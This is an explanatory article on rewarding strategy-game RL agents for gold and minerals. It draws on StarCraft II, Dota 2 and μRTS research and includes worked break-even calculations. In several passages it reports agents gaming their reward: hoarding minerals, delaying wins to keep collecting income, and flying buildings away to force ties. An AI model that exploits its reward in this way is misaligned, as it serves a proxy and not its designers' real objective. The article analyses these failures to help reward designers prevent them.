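# Rewarding game-playing agents for gold, minerals and other in-game resources

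## What is a resource reward, and why do designers use one?

A resource reward is a number that a game-playing program receives during training for gathering or keeping in-game resources such as gold, minerals or gas. Designers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to act in ways that increase the total. In a strategy game, people care most about the result, but it comes only at the end, after thousands of actions. An agent that starts out acting at random may play for a very long time without ever winning. Rewarding it for income during the game gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

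### Money in StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game in which players build and fight without taking turns. Blizzard's *StarCraft II* guide describes mining as a loop in which a worker travels to a mineral field, gathers minerals, carries them back to the base and sets out again. Minerals pay for units and buildings. Advanced ones also cost vespene gas, which workers extract from geysers. More workers bring in more income, but each worker costs minerals too, so a player must constantly choose between a larger economy later and a larger army now. In *StarCraft II*, the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI research, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) write that to win, a player must gather resources, put up production buildings, raise an army and destroy all the opponent's buildings, which is the only one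 of these steps that ends the game.

Dota 2, made by Valve, puts two teams of five on a map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a single character, called a hero. A constant stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, marches towards the enemy base, and a hero earns gold by landing the killing blow on one. Heroes also get gold from killing enemy heroes, from destroying buildings, and from a small, steady income. They spend gold on items that make them stronger, and lose some of their gold when they die. The game ends when one team destroys the Ancient, a large structure in the other team's base.

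Neither minerals nor gold wins a game by itself. A StarCraft II player with five thousand unspent minerals and no army loses to an opponent with a small squad of soldiers, and a Dota 2 hero fights no better with unspent gold than without it. PC Gamer's *SC2 Week*, a set of tips for StarCraft II players, therefore advises them to spend resources "the moment you get them".

### States, actions and returns

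Suppose an agent is playing StarCraft II. The *state* is everything about the game at one moment, including each unit's position and health and how many minerals each player has. The agent sees only part of the state, because fog hides the areas where it has no units, but we can ignore that here. An *action* is an order the agent gives in that state, such as sending a worker to a mineral field or training a soldier. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions at roughly a hundred million, since an order can also need a location on the screen. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In practice it is a neural network that takes what the agent sees and outputs a probability for each action.

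After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that comes from a rule the designer wrote, the *reward function*. Under the plainest rule for StarCraft II the reward is 0 at every step until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

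The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return.

Small differences in the discount factor γ matter a great deal in a long game. The agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained acted about three times a second, or about 5,400 times in half an hour. A win worth 1 at the end of a half-hour game counts for 0.58 at the start if γ = 0.9999, but only 0.0045 if γ = 0.999. In the second case, a reward of 0.005 for collecting a load of minerals on the next step outweighs the win.

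The StarCraft II and Dota 2 researchers both used a family of methods that works roughly as follows. The network chooses actions and also forecasts the return from each state. After the agent acts, the algorithm compares the actual return with the forecast. It makes the action more probable in that state if the return was higher than forecast, less probable if it was lower, and leaves the probability about the same if the two match.

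### Why a reward for winning alone is hard to learn from

A *sparse reward* is one the agent gets only for a rare event. A reward for winning is sparse in these games because each game has only one result. To win at StarCraft II by picking orders at random from an enormous list, an untrained agent would have to keep its workers mining, choose the right buildings in the right order, train soldiers, find the enemy base and attack it.

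Vinyals and colleagues built a practice scenario that shows how hard it is to make progress by acting at random. The player starts with a small base and gets a reward for each marine, a basic foot soldier. Making a marine is only a small step toward victory, and the designers limited the available actions to the minimum needed for it. An agent that picked at random among the valid actions still averaged less than one marine per game, while a human game tester averaged 138.

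If every game ends in a loss, the algorithm learns to predict a loss, every return matches that prediction, and training favors no action over another. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes this problem in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game for research. The agent often spends most of its training exploring inefficiently, and sometimes training ends before it reaches a single reward.

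A weaker opponent helps. In *self-play* the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so a game that runs to its natural end usually has a winner, however badly both sides play. The agent therefore receives rewards, but at first they carry very little information. OpenAI (2018) reports that in the first self-play games of OpenAI Five, its team of five neural networks for Dota 2, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. If such a game finishes, the algorithm can learn almost nothing from the result about which of the winning team's actions helped.

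*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of an agent's many actions led to the final reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the full account of the OpenAI Five project, puts a Dota 2 game at about 20,000 steps, compared with 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. A win-or-loss result provides at most one bit of information about all those decisions. After an unexpected win, the algorithm tends to reinforce the blunders along with the good moves, and it can separate them only by averaging over a great many games.

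Discounting adds to the problem by giving later rewards less weight. During one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ to 0.9997, which halves a reward's weight for every five minutes it lies ahead. That was a long horizon for the time, but a win 45 minutes away still counts for only about 1/512 as much as a win now. The designer can move γ even closer to 1 to give the win more weight, but then every return includes the effects of luck and mistakes throughout the rest of the game, which makes the comparison with the forecast noisier.

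### Paying for what happens on the way

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate events to a task's own reward in order to speed up learning. In the simplest form the agent receives, at each step,

$$r_t = z_t + w\, g_t$$

where $z_t$ is the reward for the result (zero until the game ends), $g_t$ measures some useful event in that step, and $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses. When $g_t$ measures gold, minerals or another in-game resource, the added term is a *resource reward*.

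Shaping rewards do not have to be tied to resources. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) used a capture-the-flag game and attached them to scoring events such as grabbing the flag or tagging an opponent. But where a game has an economy, designers have often rewarded economic activity. The reward function in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a toolkit for training agents in μRTS, gives 10 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The agent also gets 1 for each unit of resource it harvests, 1 for each worker it produces, 4 for each combat unit, 0.2 for constructing a building and 1 for each valid attack it orders. The designers picked these weights by hand, with very little tuning.

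*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still uses a reward with the same structure. The reward is 10 times the result, plus 0.3 for each action in which a worker harvests or returns resources, 0.2 for each base or barracks ordered, 0.5 for each combat unit ordered and 0.6 for each attack aimed at the enemy.

Designers reward agents for gold or minerals, rather than for a good position on the map, in large part because it is convenient. The game already keeps an exact count of these resources, whereas a designer would have to invent and justify a measure of good position. StarCraft II also keeps a running score based on the player's resources, units, buildings and upgrades. Human players see this score only on the final screen, but Vinyals and colleagues made it available to the agent at every step.

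The resource count also changes almost constantly. Workers keep bringing in loads, so the reward arrives soon after the orders that led to it. The algorithm then has to assign credit among only a few dozen actions, instead of the thousands it would have to consider if it were rewarded for the result of the game. An agent that can't yet build a barracks can still learn that sending an idle worker to the minerals was a good idea.

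Designers also reward resources because gaining them is linked with winning. Berner and colleagues rewarded things that Dota 2 players generally agree are good, including gaining resources. OpenAI had earlier said the reward consisted mostly of figures, such as net worth, that human players track to judge how they are doing. Vinyals and colleagues say only that StarCraft II's running score correlates with winning or losing "to some extent".

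Designers can reward resources in several ways. Say that an agent mines 100 minerals and spends 60 of them on a soldier. An *income bonus* rewards the 100 minerals gathered and deducts nothing for the purchase, as the harvesting rewards in μRTS do. A *stock-change bonus* rewards the change in the unspent stock, which is 40 here, so buying the soldier lowers the agent's reward. A *holding bonus* rewards those 40 minerals again at every step they remain unspent. The designer can also reward changes in the *asset score*, which is the unspent stock plus the value of the units and buildings bought with it. This gives the agent 100, and takes 60 back if the enemy kills the soldier.

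### A means that the reward treats as an end

Minerals are useful in the game because players can spend them on things that help them win. A resource reward credits the agent for collecting minerals whether or not it spends them, and a holding bonus gives it more reward if it doesn't. A human player knows what minerals are for and stops collecting them when an attack would finish the game, but the agent has only the return to guide it. Under the weights in *Gym-μRTS*, ten harvested units of resource are worth as much as a victory before discounting, and the harvest usually comes first, so it is discounted less. With the 2026 weights, 34 harvest and return actions are enough to exceed the reward for a win.

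Designers know that maximising these rewards may not maximise wins. *Gym-μRTS* notes that an agent can gain more shaped reward through other useful behaviour than by winning, and *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* acknowledges that its intermediate rewards "need not rank policies identically to win rate". Huang and Ontañón consider it a critical drawback of shaping that the agent sometimes learns to optimise the shaped reward instead of the real objective.

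The correlation between wealth and winning also supports resource rewards less than it appears to. It comes from games between players who gather resources in order to spend them, and among such players the richer one does tend to be ahead. An agent in training may not play like them. If it can raise its resource count in a way that no one trying to win would bother with, such as leaving the workers to mine and doing nothing else, training will push it to do so, and the correlation from ordinary games doesn't predict whether it will win. Gathering or keeping resources beyond what helps to win is usually called *hoarding*. Some StarCraft II agents kept mining in this way and never won a game. Shaping does not necessarily cause hoarding, since one class of shaping rewards provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a fixed reward for every mineral mined does not belong to that class.

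## What did StarCraft II agents do when they were paid for minerals?

Most agents rewarded for minerals left their starting workers mining and did nothing else. DeepMind and Blizzard ran the experiment in 2017 to launch the StarCraft II Learning Environment, software that lets a program play the game with roughly the clicks and commands a person would use. Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents on the result of the game and others on a running score that rises when workers deliver minerals. No agent in either group won a game. The agents trained on the score were also poor at raising it, so their behavior does not prove that resource rewards cause hoarding.

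### The result and the Blizzard score

The first reward was the plain one for the result alone. The second was the change in StarCraft II's running score, the Blizzard score:

$$S_t = \text{unspent minerals and gas} + \text{units and buildings} + \text{upgrades}$$

$$r_{t+1} = S_{t+1} - S_t$$

A unit or building counts toward the score from when production starts until the enemy destroys it. The score is an asset score with research added, so mining raises it, losses lower it and spending leaves it unchanged.

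An agent with this reward has no reason to avoid spending. Buying a worker doesn't reduce the total reward, and each load the worker later brings home adds to it, so an agent with a bigger economy earns much more reward.

The formula doesn't include the enemy. An agent gains nothing directly by destroying the opponent's base, and every soldier it loses in the attack counts against it. Attacking can help only indirectly, by removing an enemy that would otherwise kill the agent's workers. Winning adds nothing either, and it stops the income by ending the game.

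### The 2017 experiment

The agents played as Terran, one of the game's three races, against the easiest built-in opponent, also Terran, on a map used in ranked human play. Games still running after 30 minutes ended in a tie. The training algorithm was A3C, which had already produced state-of-the-art results in other environments.

Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural networks. Atari-net, adapted from a network for Atari games, compresses the picture of the map before choosing an action. FullyConv keeps the map's layout, which should make it easier to pick a place to click. The third adds a memory to FullyConv. For each method, they did 100 training runs with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the best. Each run lasted 600 million steps, or nearly seven years of play at the game's fast speed.

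The agents rewarded for the game's result never found a workable strategy. The most successful one, a FullyConv agent without memory, learned to avoid constant losses by lifting off its Terran buildings, which can fly, and keeping them out of the enemy's range until time ran out. A player loses only when all their buildings are destroyed, so this earned the agent a tie, which scored 0 instead of the −1 for a loss.

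The agents rewarded with the Blizzard score settled on strategies that didn't interrupt the workers' mining. Most of them kept the initial mining going and built no further units or structures.

The agents rewarded for the result had the same networks and algorithm and didn't win either, so the score doesn't explain the lack of wins. Rewarding the score didn't fix a method that was already failing, but the experiment can't show that the score made a capable agent worse, because there was no capable agent to compare with.

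### Bad at mining, too

The StarCraft II Learning Environment also includes seven mini-games, small scenarios that each isolate a part of play. In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent starts with a small base and is rewarded for all the resources it collects within a time limit. There is no enemy to fight or match to win, so the agent should gather as much as it can. A good player does this by building more workers and expanding to new mineral fields.

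BuildMarines, the scenario in which random play produced less than one marine per game, makes a useful comparison because it rewards soldiers instead of income. These are the average scores in both, with each trained network represented by its best settings:

| Player | CollectMineralsAndGas | BuildMarines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random valid actions | 12 | under 1 |
| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 | 8 |
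| Atari-net | 3,356 | under 1 |
| FullyConv | 3,978 | 3 |
| FullyConv with memory | 3,351 | 6 |
| DeepMind game tester | 6,880 | 138 |
| Grandmaster | 7,566 | 133 |

The best agent collected 53% of what the grandmaster did. Vinyals and colleagues report that only the best convolutional agent learned to produce more workers and put them to mining, which presumably accounts for its score of 3,978. The other two networks scored within five points of each other, which suggests that both had reached the same limit, roughly what the starting workers collect if left alone.

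The score of 12 for random play helps to explain why agents got stuck there. Random orders evidently wreck the economy, presumably by pulling workers off the minerals, so the first thing an agent can learn is to leave the workers alone. Doing so raises income immediately, whereas buying more workers takes longer to help, because each new worker has to finish training and walk to the minerals. A3C updated the network after every 40 steps, about 14 seconds of play, and accounted for any later income only through the network's own forecast. An agent that has never tried adding workers has no good basis for that forecast.

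It is hard to blame the reward for minerals in particular, because the agents did even worse on BuildMarines, where they had every reason to spend minerals. After 600 million steps, the best trained agent averaged 6 marines, fewer than the 8 that Vinyals and colleagues got from the best of a set of randomly generated, untrained networks. Apparently these agents couldn't handle any task that required growing an economy first.

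Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, attributed part of the 2017 failure to the interface. The agent had to select a unit on the screen and then command it in a separate action, with no indication that the two actions were linked. DeepMind's later agent AlphaStar could choose a unit and command it in a single action. It succeeded with a similar algorithm, but it also had a better network, human data and far more computing power.

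### Failing to optimise a reward, and optimising the wrong one

Two different faults can leave an agent with a large stock of unspent minerals. $R(\pi)$ is the agent's expected total reward under policy $\pi$, and $W(\pi)$ is how often that policy wins.

The agent has *failed to optimise* its reward if some other policy it could have followed has a higher $R$. You can detect this by comparing the agent with one that scores higher under the same reward. The reward is the *wrong one* if the policy with the highest $R$ wins less often than some other policy. This depends on the game and the reward function, not on what any particular agent learns.

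In CollectMineralsAndGas, the human scores show that the agents failed to optimise their reward. The full-game agents almost certainly failed too, since they also kept only their initial workers, and building more brings in extra minerals without lowering the Blizzard score.

The Blizzard score was, by its definition, also the wrong reward, at least as a complete replacement for the game's result. An agent that was very good at maximising the score would spread its bases across the map and keep enough of an army to protect them. It might destroy nearly everything the enemy owned, then leave one building standing and mine until time ran out. That agent would never win, but it would play nothing like the agents of 2017, which didn't build a second base or even a second batch of workers.

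Longer training, better exploration or a simpler interface can help an agent that fails to optimise its reward, but if the reward is wrong, they may only make the agent hoard minerals more efficiently. To tell which problem you have, it helps to have a strong human or scripted player play for the same reward and see what total they can reach. The number of minerals the agent has banked won't tell you.

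### Counting the enemy's units

Later researchers mostly did not reward their agents for minerals. They changed the learning problem and the reward at the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute their results to either change.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a win-or-loss reward was too sparse and slowed training down. They used supply instead, the amount of population capacity that a player's units take up. If $d_t$ is the agent's supply minus the enemy's, the reward is

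$$r_t = d_t - d_{t-1}$$

and over a whole game it adds up to the final difference in supply. Unspent minerals count for nothing until the agent turns them into units. Killing an enemy unit pays as much as producing one of the same size, so this reward fills the biggest gap in the Blizzard score. Whatever one player gains, the other loses.

The agent trained by self-play and played the game's built-in opponents only in testing. It won 86 of 100 games against the "Harder" opponent, level 5 of 10, and 92 of 100 when fog hid the enemy, with a scouting module to fill in the missing information. But its neural networks had an easier task than those of 2017 because they controlled only two of the agent's six modules, one choosing what to build and the other where to send the army. One script played the first two minutes from a published opening. Another assigned the workers and kept them mining,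 so the agent couldn't ruin its economy with a stray click.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of training the two networks while keeping the reward fixed. When they trained both together from scratch, the agent beat the Harder opponent in 25% of games. When they first trained each network separately and then continued training one at a time, it won 86%. This difference is a good reason to doubt that the reward alone explains how well an agent plays.

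### Paying up to an expert's level

Pang, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University limited the reward their agent could earn by building (*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft*, 2019). They split the agent into a controller and two sub-policies, one for the base and one for battle. Each sub-policy chose among *macro-actions*, short sequences such as "select a worker, then build a gateway", which the researchers extracted from recordings of expert games. The agent played Protoss on a small map, with only two kinds of soldier and a 15-minute limit.

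They tried the result, the Blizzard score and a reward of their own design. Liu and colleagues give the details of that design in their 2022 paper, an extended version of this work. For each type of unit or building, they took the average number that experts owned at the end of a game:

- 8 pylons, the structures that raise the population limit
- 2 gas extractors
- 5 gateways, which produce soldiers
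- 2 cybernetics cores, which unlock better soldiers
- 16 workers
- 40 soldiers

The agent gets a point for each new unit or building while its count is below the expert figure, and loses a point for each one beyond that. At the end it also receives

$$50z - 10M$$

where $z$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the result and $M$ is the length of the game in minutes.

In this design, mining earns no reward except through what the minerals buy, and the seventeenth worker lowers the reward. When the game ends, a win scores 100 points more than a loss at the same minute, but ten extra minutes subtract 100 points. The ending therefore scores −80 for a defeat after 3 minutes and −90 for a victory after 14 minutes. This shows how easily a hand-made reward can rank a loss above a win, though it doesn't make losing quickly the best policy overall, because the agent could still earn points by building up first.

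The agent's best version won 93 of 100 games against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat. A version with a simpler battle script first produced workers until its mineral fields were nearly full, then switched to producing soldiers and attacked once it had enough. Small changes to the reward visibly changed how the agent played. When the researchers added 5 points for each Stalker, a ranged soldier, the agent massed Stalkers before attacking.

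Pang and colleagues found that the result reward did about as well as the designed reward against weak opponents but clearly worse against level 7 opponents. That comparison covered only about 50 rounds of training, and Liu and colleagues say they ran it twice.

They were also unhappy with the Blizzard score. During training against level 2, the score and the win rate did not always rise together, and they write that an agent trying to improve its score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best opportunity to win. Unlike the 2017 agents, this one could build an army and use it, so it is much more plausible here that the reward was the problem. But the evidence is thin because it rests on a single chart, and the 2019 and 2022 papers differ on which version of the agent the chart describes.

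Liu and colleagues report that an agent can still learn from selected parts of the score. The base sub-policy can use the value of the units and buildings it produces and the time that workers and production buildings spend idle. The battle sub-policy can use the value of what it kills. All of these measure what the agent does with its economy, and none counts unspent resources.

### Back to win or loss

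At levels 8 to 10, the built-in players cheat with extra vision, extra resources or both. For these levels, the Nanjing group replaced the designed reward with one based only on the game's result. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent may chase hand-designed rewards instead of winning. Learning from the result was slower at first but eventually worked better.

The win rates look like strong evidence for switching to the result reward. The earlier agent won 74%, 71% and 43% of its games against the three cheating levels. The first agent with the result reward won 79%, 87% and 86%, and after further changes to the network and training settings, the agent won 96%, 97% and 94%.

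But the earlier agent had trained only against level 7 and had never met a cheating opponent before the test. The new one trained against them directly and had three layers of decision-making instead of two. Liu and colleagues say that the extra layer and the result reward were both necessary, and that either change alone made performance worse. They also saved a model only when its win rate in the latest round beat the previous record. Because training fluctuated wildly, this tends to select lucky rounds and inflate the 79%, 87% and 86%. The results show that an agent can learn to beat these opponents without being rewarded for its economy, but not that removing that reward made it better.

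The macro-actions are probably a large part of why a reward for the result worked here after failing completely in 2017. A player that picked macro-actions at random beat level 7 in 3% of games, while one without them never won. Those few wins give the algorithm something to reinforce. In 2017 there were no wins at all, even against the easiest opponent.

### Learning the economy from human games

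DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, learned its basic economic skills from people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the network, without any reward, to predict the actions of human players in a large collection of recorded games. The resulting agent already ranked above 84% of human players, so it must have been able to mine, add workers and spend what it mined.

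DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to win as often as possible against a varied group of other agents, which it called a league. It kept the agent close to human play in two ways. It penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation stage. In some games, it also gave the agent a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy. In other games, the agent could choose its own strategy.

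Liu and colleagues, who built a small copy of AlphaStar, reward the agent for matching a human strategy in four areas: build order, units built, upgrades and effects. None of these directly rewards collecting minerals. If the human in the recording built many workers early, the agent earns reward for doing the same. Once the human stopped adding workers and made soldiers, building more workers would take the agent away from the human's pattern. The reward therefore encourages the human's balance between economy and army, while an income bonus would keep rewarding extra income.

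AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. DeepMind tested how much the human data contributed in a simplified setting with one map and one race. On a rating scale where a player that never acts gets 0, the agent with all the human data reached 1,540. Without the strategy summaries and their rewards, it reached 1,400. With no human data, it reached 149, below the 418 of the built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Even with a much better network and training method than in 2017, learning to win from scratch still failed at that scale. The strategy rewards helped, but most of the gain came from imitating people and then staying close to how they play.

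Imitation requires many recorded games. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used 309,571 recordings of games in which both players were Zerg, one of StarCraft II's races. Its agent beat the level-7 opponent in 90% of games before any reinforcement learning. After league training, it beat a Diamond league player 5–0 and two players from the higher Master league 5–0 and 4–1.

After learning to imitate 90 recordings, the small copy of AlphaStar beat the easiest opponent in 15% of games. Three days of training that rewarded it only for the game's result raised that to 74%, but it never beat the level 7 opponent. Evidently, this reward could improve a weak starting policy, but not very far on one machine.

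### StarCraft II work in 2025 and 2026

Recent StarCraft II projects often don't reward agents for minerals, because they study a part of the game without an economy or don't rely on a reward to teach agents to manage one. *Two-Bridge* (2026) is a benchmark without minerals, in which small teams of units play games of up to five minutes. Its agents earn reward for getting closer to a target, damaging and killing enemy units, and finishing the task, and they lose reward when their own units take damage.

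*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) has a language model play a text version of StarCraft II, with expert tactics written into its instructions. The system collected mainly minerals for the first eight minutes, then a lot of gas for its later army. The paper plots these resource counts afterwards to explain how the system beat the built-in opponent. This is much safer than using them as a reward, since nothing in the system's play depends on raising them.

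Some agents in other strategy games are still rewarded for gathering resources. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (October 2026) rewards harvesting but does not directly reward producing workers. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports superhuman play in a simpler online game, using a reward based only on the game's result.

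## When does paying for resources make hoarding the best way to play?

Hoarding is the best way to play when extra gathering adds more to the return than winning does. A designer can check for this before training by writing down one game that ends in a win and another spent gathering, then adding up the rewards for each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Seven of the nine published reward functions they could check gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

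The same calculation gives a *break-even weight* for resource rewards. If the bonus is larger than this, an agent gets a higher return from gathering resources without winning than from winning.

### A 20-step game

In an invented game that lasts at most 20 steps, mining adds 10 minerals a step. The attacker mines for 5 steps, spends all 50 minerals on an army in step 6, and wins in step 8 without mining again, for a reward of 1. The miner mines for all 20 steps and draws, for a reward of 0.

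There is no discount at first, so the return is the sum of the rewards. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting, which they treat as an aid to learning rather than part of the task.

With an income bonus of 0.01 per mineral, the attacker gets 0.5 for mining and 1 for winning, or 1.5 in total, while the miner gets 2.0. The miner gathers 150 more minerals but does not get the 1 for winning, so the two returns are equal when the bonus is 1/150, or about 0.0067, per mineral.

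The attacker falls behind here because winning ends the game and stops the income, not because buying the army reduces its reward. An agent with this bonus therefore learns to prolong the game. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same incentive in imitation learning, where the agent's reward comes from a classifier that scores how closely the agent's behavior matches an expert's. If that reward is positive at every step, the agent has a reason to move in loops near the expert's path and never finish the task.

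A holding bonus rewards the agent for its unspent minerals at the end of every step. Summed over all steps, the attacker's stock comes to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150, and the miner's to 10 + 20 + … + 200 = 2,100. With a bonus of 0.001 per mineral per step, the attacker gets 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 and the miner gets 2.1. The two totals are equal when the bonus is 1/1,950 per mineral per step, and the miner gets more at any higher bonus.

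Spending minerals also reduces this bonus, especially early in the game. If the agent buys the army in step 6 of a game that runs to step 20, it loses 50 × 15 × 0.001 = 0.75, three quarters of the reward for a win. If it buys the same army in step 18, it loses 0.15. The agent therefore learns to hoard its minerals. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a small example of similar behavior in an agent rewarded for being near resources. The agent walked up to an axe and then to a deer, in the right order, but used neither.

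A stock-change bonus of 0.01 gives the attacker 0.5 for mining, then deducts the same amount, now equal to half the reward for a win, when the agent buys the army. The attacker finishes with 1.0 for the win, while the miner finishes with 2.0. The two strategies would earn the same reward at a weight of 1/200. If an attack has less than an even chance of succeeding and failure would mean a draw, the agent does better to keep the 50 minerals, even if it then sits idle for the rest of the game.

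Not all spending suffers equally, though. A worker that costs 50 minerals and brings home 60 before the end raises the final stock by 10, so the agent still has a reason to buy it. Soldiers bring nothing home. The bonus therefore discourages an army much more than a bigger economy. (If the agent also had to give back the reward for its remaining stock when the game ended, this would be potential-based shaping, and the miner's 2.0 would drop to 0.)

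An asset score, such as the Blizzard score in StarCraft II, doesn't change when the agent buys the army, so with a weight of 0.01 the returns are 1.5 and 2.0, the same as with the income bonus. But the score drops when soldiers die. If the attacker loses its whole army while winning, its return falls to 1.0 and the break-even weight to 1/200, the same as for the stock-change bonus. An agent with this reward learns to avoid battles, including those it would win but lose soldiers in.

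If the game lasts at most $T$ steps, mining brings in $m$ minerals a step, the attacker mines for $k$ steps and spends everything, and a win is worth $V$, the break-even weights are

$$w_{\text{income}} = \frac{V}{m(T-k)}, \qquad w_{\text{stock-change}} = \frac{V}{mT},$$

$$w_{\text{asset}} = \frac{V}{m(T-k)+L}, \qquad w_{\text{holding}} = \frac{2V}{m\,[\,T(T+1)-k(k+1)\,]}$$

where $L$ is the value of the units the attacker loses. Doubling the time limit to 40 steps lowers the break-even weight for the income bonus from 1/150 to 1/350. For the holding bonus it drops from 1/1,950 to 1/8,050, because the stock grows as the game goes on and the bonus counts all of it at every step. A weight that is safe in short practice games may not be safe in full-length ones.

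### Winning as late as possible

The break-even weight comes from comparing only two ways to play, and neither is the best in this game. A late attacker could mine for 17 steps, spend 50 minerals on an army in step 18 and win in step 20.

| Reward | Attacker | Miner | Late attacker | Break-even weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income bonus, 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1/150 |
| Holding bonus, 0.001 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 2.89 | 1/1,950 |
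| Stock-change bonus, 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1/200 |
| Asset score, 0.01, army survives | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1/150 |
| Asset score, 0.01, army lost | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1/200 |

The late attacker always earns more reward than the early attacker, however small the bonus, because both get the full reward for winning and the late one has more minerals. Setting the weight below break-even therefore stops the agent from giving up the win, but not from delaying it.

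That would be harmless if a late win were as certain as an early one. But a real opponent uses the extra time as well. Knox and colleagues suggest finding the probability at which a reward function is indifferent between a safe choice and a gamble, and one of their illustrations is a video-game agent that can finish a level at once or stay for more points and risk running out of time. Here the safe choice is to attack early and win for certain. The gamble is to mine for 12 more steps and then win with probability $p$, or else draw. With an income bonus of weight $w$, the returns are equal when

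$$50w + 1 = 170w + p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 120w.$$

With a weight of 0.001, less than a sixth of the break-even weight, $p$ is 0.88, so the agent would give up a certain win for an 88% chance of winning and 120 minerals. With a weight of 0.01, it would take the minerals even if that left it no chance of winning.

Is there a weight small enough to leave the best policy alone? Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, give a sufficient condition. They study a penalty on actions whose outcomes differ from the ones the designer prefers, but the same argument works for a bonus. Let $b$ be the largest bonus the agent can get in one step, and assume that in every state one action is strictly best under the original reward. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount of return that any wrong action costs. The original policy remains optimal if

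$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} < \Delta.$$

Without discounting, the 20-step game fails this condition because early and late wins both return 1 under the original reward, so no single action is strictly best. Wu and colleagues point out that any positive weight can break ties between policies. Their condition can also be hard to use in a full strategy game because the designer would need to know $\Delta$.

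### What discounting changes

Discounting favors the attacker in one respect, because much of the miner's income arrives after step 8. With γ = 0.9 and an income bonus of 0.01, the attacker's return at the start is 0.888 (0.410 from mining plus 0.478 from the win), and the miner's is 0.878. With γ = 0.99, the miner's return is higher, at 1.821 compared with 1.422 for the attacker. The miner's return overtakes the attacker's at about γ = 0.906.

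But the late attacker gets 0.968 with γ = 0.9, which beats them both. If the agent mines for one more step before attacking, it gains $10w\gamma^5$ and its win loses $\gamma^7 - \gamma^8$ in value. The delay therefore pays whenever

$$10w > \gamma^2(1-\gamma).$$

That happens at any weight above 0.0081 when γ = 0.9, and at any weight above 0.00098 when γ = 0.99. The second threshold is about a seventh of the weight at which mining to the end overtakes the early attack.

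Kostrikov and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, and the alternative is to step back once and repeat the first move. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has the higher return only if the first move's reward is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. In their example it is 63%, so the direct route would have the higher return only if γ were below roughly 0.73.

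Discounts that strong are useless in a long game. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in under seven steps, or a little over two seconds for the StarCraft II agents of Vinyals and colleagues. *Gym-μRTS* uses γ = 0.99, and even then a win 230 or more steps away adds less to the return than one unit of resource harvested now, although the win's reward is ten times as large.

The best agent trained with that reward nevertheless won 91% of its evaluation games. Adding up returns shows which behavior a reward favors, but an agent may learn something else, or may find that it has to beat the opponent to keep its income. However, the researchers found that training runs with almost the same shaped return often had very different win-or-loss results.

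Raising γ gives more weight to the eventual win, but also to all the income the agent could collect by waiting, and it can slow or spoil the training. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four standard algorithms to control simulated robots in tasks with no final step. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually made the results worse. On one version of a walking task with a humanoid robot, the algorithms' lead over random actions shrank by 42% to 75%. Games do end, so these figures may not apply to them, but a designer can't assume that a larger γ won't harm training.

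### Making the win worth more

In the 20-step game, a large enough reward for winning lets the attacker outscore the miner. The win reward must exceed 1.5 with an income bonus of 0.01, 1.95 with a holding bonus of 0.001, and 2.0 with a stock-change bonus of 0.01. A win reward of 10 would be enough in all three cases.

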